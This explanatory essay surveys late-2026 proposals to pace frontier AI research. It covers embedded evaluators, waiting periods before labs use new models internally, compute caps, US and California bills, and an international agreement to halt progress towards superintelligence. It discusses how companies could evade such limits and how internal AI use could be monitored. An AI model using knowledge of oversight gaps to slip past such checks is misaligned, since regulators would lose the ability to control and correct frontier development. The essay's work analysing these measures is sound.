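The statement asks for the ability to slow down but doesn't ask anyone to do so yet, which helps explain why people with different views could sign it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he thought a planned approach would be better than a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive.

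By September, some leaders at AI companies wanted to slow down soon. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei said that parts of the second would need government support because companies face legal obstacles to coordinating. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a framework for pacing immediately.

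### Seeing inside the company

No limit on internal use will work unless someone knows which models a company has and what its staff do with them. The simplest way to find out is to require the company to report it. Useful figures would include the test scores of its best internal model, how much of its research AI does, how much faster its models are improving, and how it divides its computing power between research and customers.

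Such reports would show whether a company's private models were getting further ahead of its public ones. But the company would collect the figures itself and could choose the measures that suited it. It might also withhold the most informative figures, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence, on the grounds that they would help rivals. Companies could give those figures to a regulator in confidence, so that someone outside could check them without rivals seeing them.

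An outside assessor can go further and examine the records behind the figures. Amodei wants evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees, and compares them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would check a company's finished models and how it trains them, and report incidents. They could also check whether a company follows a rule like Howard's. For example, Anthropic could run its frontier development classifier on its own staff's requests and let evaluators read a random sample of flagged and unflagged requests.

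In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. A voluntary arrangement has weaknesses, because the company can end it, refuse a request or redact the findings. A few evaluators could also easily miss something among thousands of staff and far more AI agents. In a September letter to the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked for mandatory, independent audits and for models to be examined before companies use them internally.

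*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force, a body dealing with superintelligence, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This is only a partial step, because an auditor that depends on a company for its fees has a reason not to upset it. A bank supervisor doesn't have that problem because it works for the state.

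### Making new models wait

On 30 November Anthropic announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei recommends that the law require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to commercial pressure. The company had gone public earlier that month, and its shares had briefly fallen below their initial price.

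The waiting period is a temporary version of Howard's ban, without the requirement to share the model with rivals. It has a similar weakness, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research 10% faster than the old one, a 60-day wait delays progress by between five and six days. If it would make research twice as fast, the wait delays progress by 30 days. A waiting period has little effect while models improve in small steps, but a larger effect if each model greatly speeds up work on the next.

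Two analyses have estimated the total delay using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the delay to two milestones, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that matches the best human AI researchers | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
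|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days, or 60 to 90 days in Lifland's estimates | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The total delay can be longer than one waiting period because each new AI model has its own wait. Both sets of estimates come from the same model, so their similarity doesn't independently confirm them. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

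Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that these waiting periods would provide much less time than that. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland calculates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. Anthropic says the postponement let it move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A delay can therefore improve safety in ways that the forecasting model leaves out.

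To enforce a waiting period, evaluators would need to know when a company last changed a model's weights and which models its researchers were using. The company might divide one large improvement into many small ones and argue that none was big enough to require a wait. It might also have the new model write training material for the old one, so the rule would need to cover the new model's output as well as direct use of the model.

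A government could instead cap the share of computing power that a company spends on research. By Greenblatt's formula, halving research compute would immediately reduce research output by about 27%. Once AI did all the research, halving compute would halve output, because the AI researchers would need the same chips as the experiments. An inspector could check the company's records of chip use, but many uses are hard to classify. For example, a model that serves customers may also produce data that the company later trains on.

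OpenAI has proposed limiting the capabilities themselves. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Such a limit addresses the actual worry most directly, but it needs tests that can measure models beyond human ability, and today's models are already becoming too capable for existing tests.

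### What the bills would do

Three serious bills on frontier AI are before the US Congress or in draft. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would affect a company's use of its own models.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and the draft in early December. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would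 begin in mid-2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to match the best human AI researchers before then.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model. A company can use a model for its own research without releasing it, so this requirement alone wouldn't stop it from building a successor. The bill's evaluations and blocking power could do more to limit such use if they also cover internal models. The third bill, Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards.

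Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much broader ban in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026). The bill would therefore restrict companies' internal work as well as their products. It hasn't become law either, and in November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. A narrower ban would have to define recursive self-improvement precisely, because AI companies have used their models for routine parts of development for years. Bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

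Anthropic's lobbying has been less ambitious than Amodei's essays. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticises a draft federal bill that the company had circulated to lawmakers and that leaked in October. Hashim thinks the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act at the time and might have made a dangerous release legally harder to stop. In his second essay, six weeks later, Amodei supports government power to block internal training and use, and says states should mostly be free to go further than federal law.

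California state senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced on 7 December, would restrict internal use most directly. It would impose a waiting period and a cap on research compute, both from April 2027, but doesn't yet specify the length of the wait or the level of the cap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill, though he was unwilling to support anything similar a year earlier.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, also support the bill but find several loopholes. It covers only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a new model just below that limit might be better than the older, larger model a company would have to use during the wait. The bill also wouldn't require independent checks of how companies divide their computing power until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins.

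SB 27 has another loophole. A frontier developer couldn't use its new model for research during the wait, but a start-up could use the same model and pass the results back. A block like Anthropic's on customers' frontier development would help to close this loophole. Such a block makes much more sense alongside a limit on the developer than alone, because then neither the developer nor its customers could do the work.

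### An international agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation, thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods, and wants to stop work on it everywhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, but let people keep using existing AI. Anthropic's block does nearly the reverse, since it restricts customers while the company's own research continues.

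The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Governments would find and track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s together outside a monitored site. At the speeds used earlier for a university group, 16 of these chips would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. A secret project would therefore need many more chips, which would make it easier to find.

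A limit on computing power weakens as software improves. If training became three times as efficient each year, then in four years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve as much as one about 80 times larger does today. The agreement would therefore also restrict research on better training methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so governments could watch for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Violations become harder to detect as AI takes over research, because a secret project would need fewer people who might reveal it.

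Countries that broke the agreement would face sanctions and visa bans at first, and possibly more forceful attempts to disrupt their projects, which could cause a conflict. Scher and colleagues think their proposal would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was written, but acknowledge that the political will didn't exist. Since then, the United States has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline would be a very small measure compared with the two countries letting each other's inspectors into their data centres.

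### Cost and rivals abroad

Slower progress delays medicines and other benefits along with the dangers. Companies that slow down may also lose customers and investors, as Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged. These drawbacks are small for a two-week wait but could be enormous for a halt lasting decades. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the next models would be and whether researchers would use the extra time well.

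A limit in one country also lets others catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. The best Chinese open model was about three months behind on a general index in early December 2026, though open models may lag by eight to ten months on private tests. If a 60-day waiting period delayed American companies by 126 days, and Chinese companies continued at the same speed, the delay would be longer than the three-month lead.

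Slowing American developers would probably slow Chinese ones too, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier*, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to distil and fewer advances to steal. The effect would last only while Chinese developers are behind, and people disagree about how much they depend on American models. Amodei would also tighten controls on chips, which would restrict Chinese developers even if they stopped copying.

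Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than any American lead would last, and that domestic limits therefore can't be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If China refused, he would resume research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.
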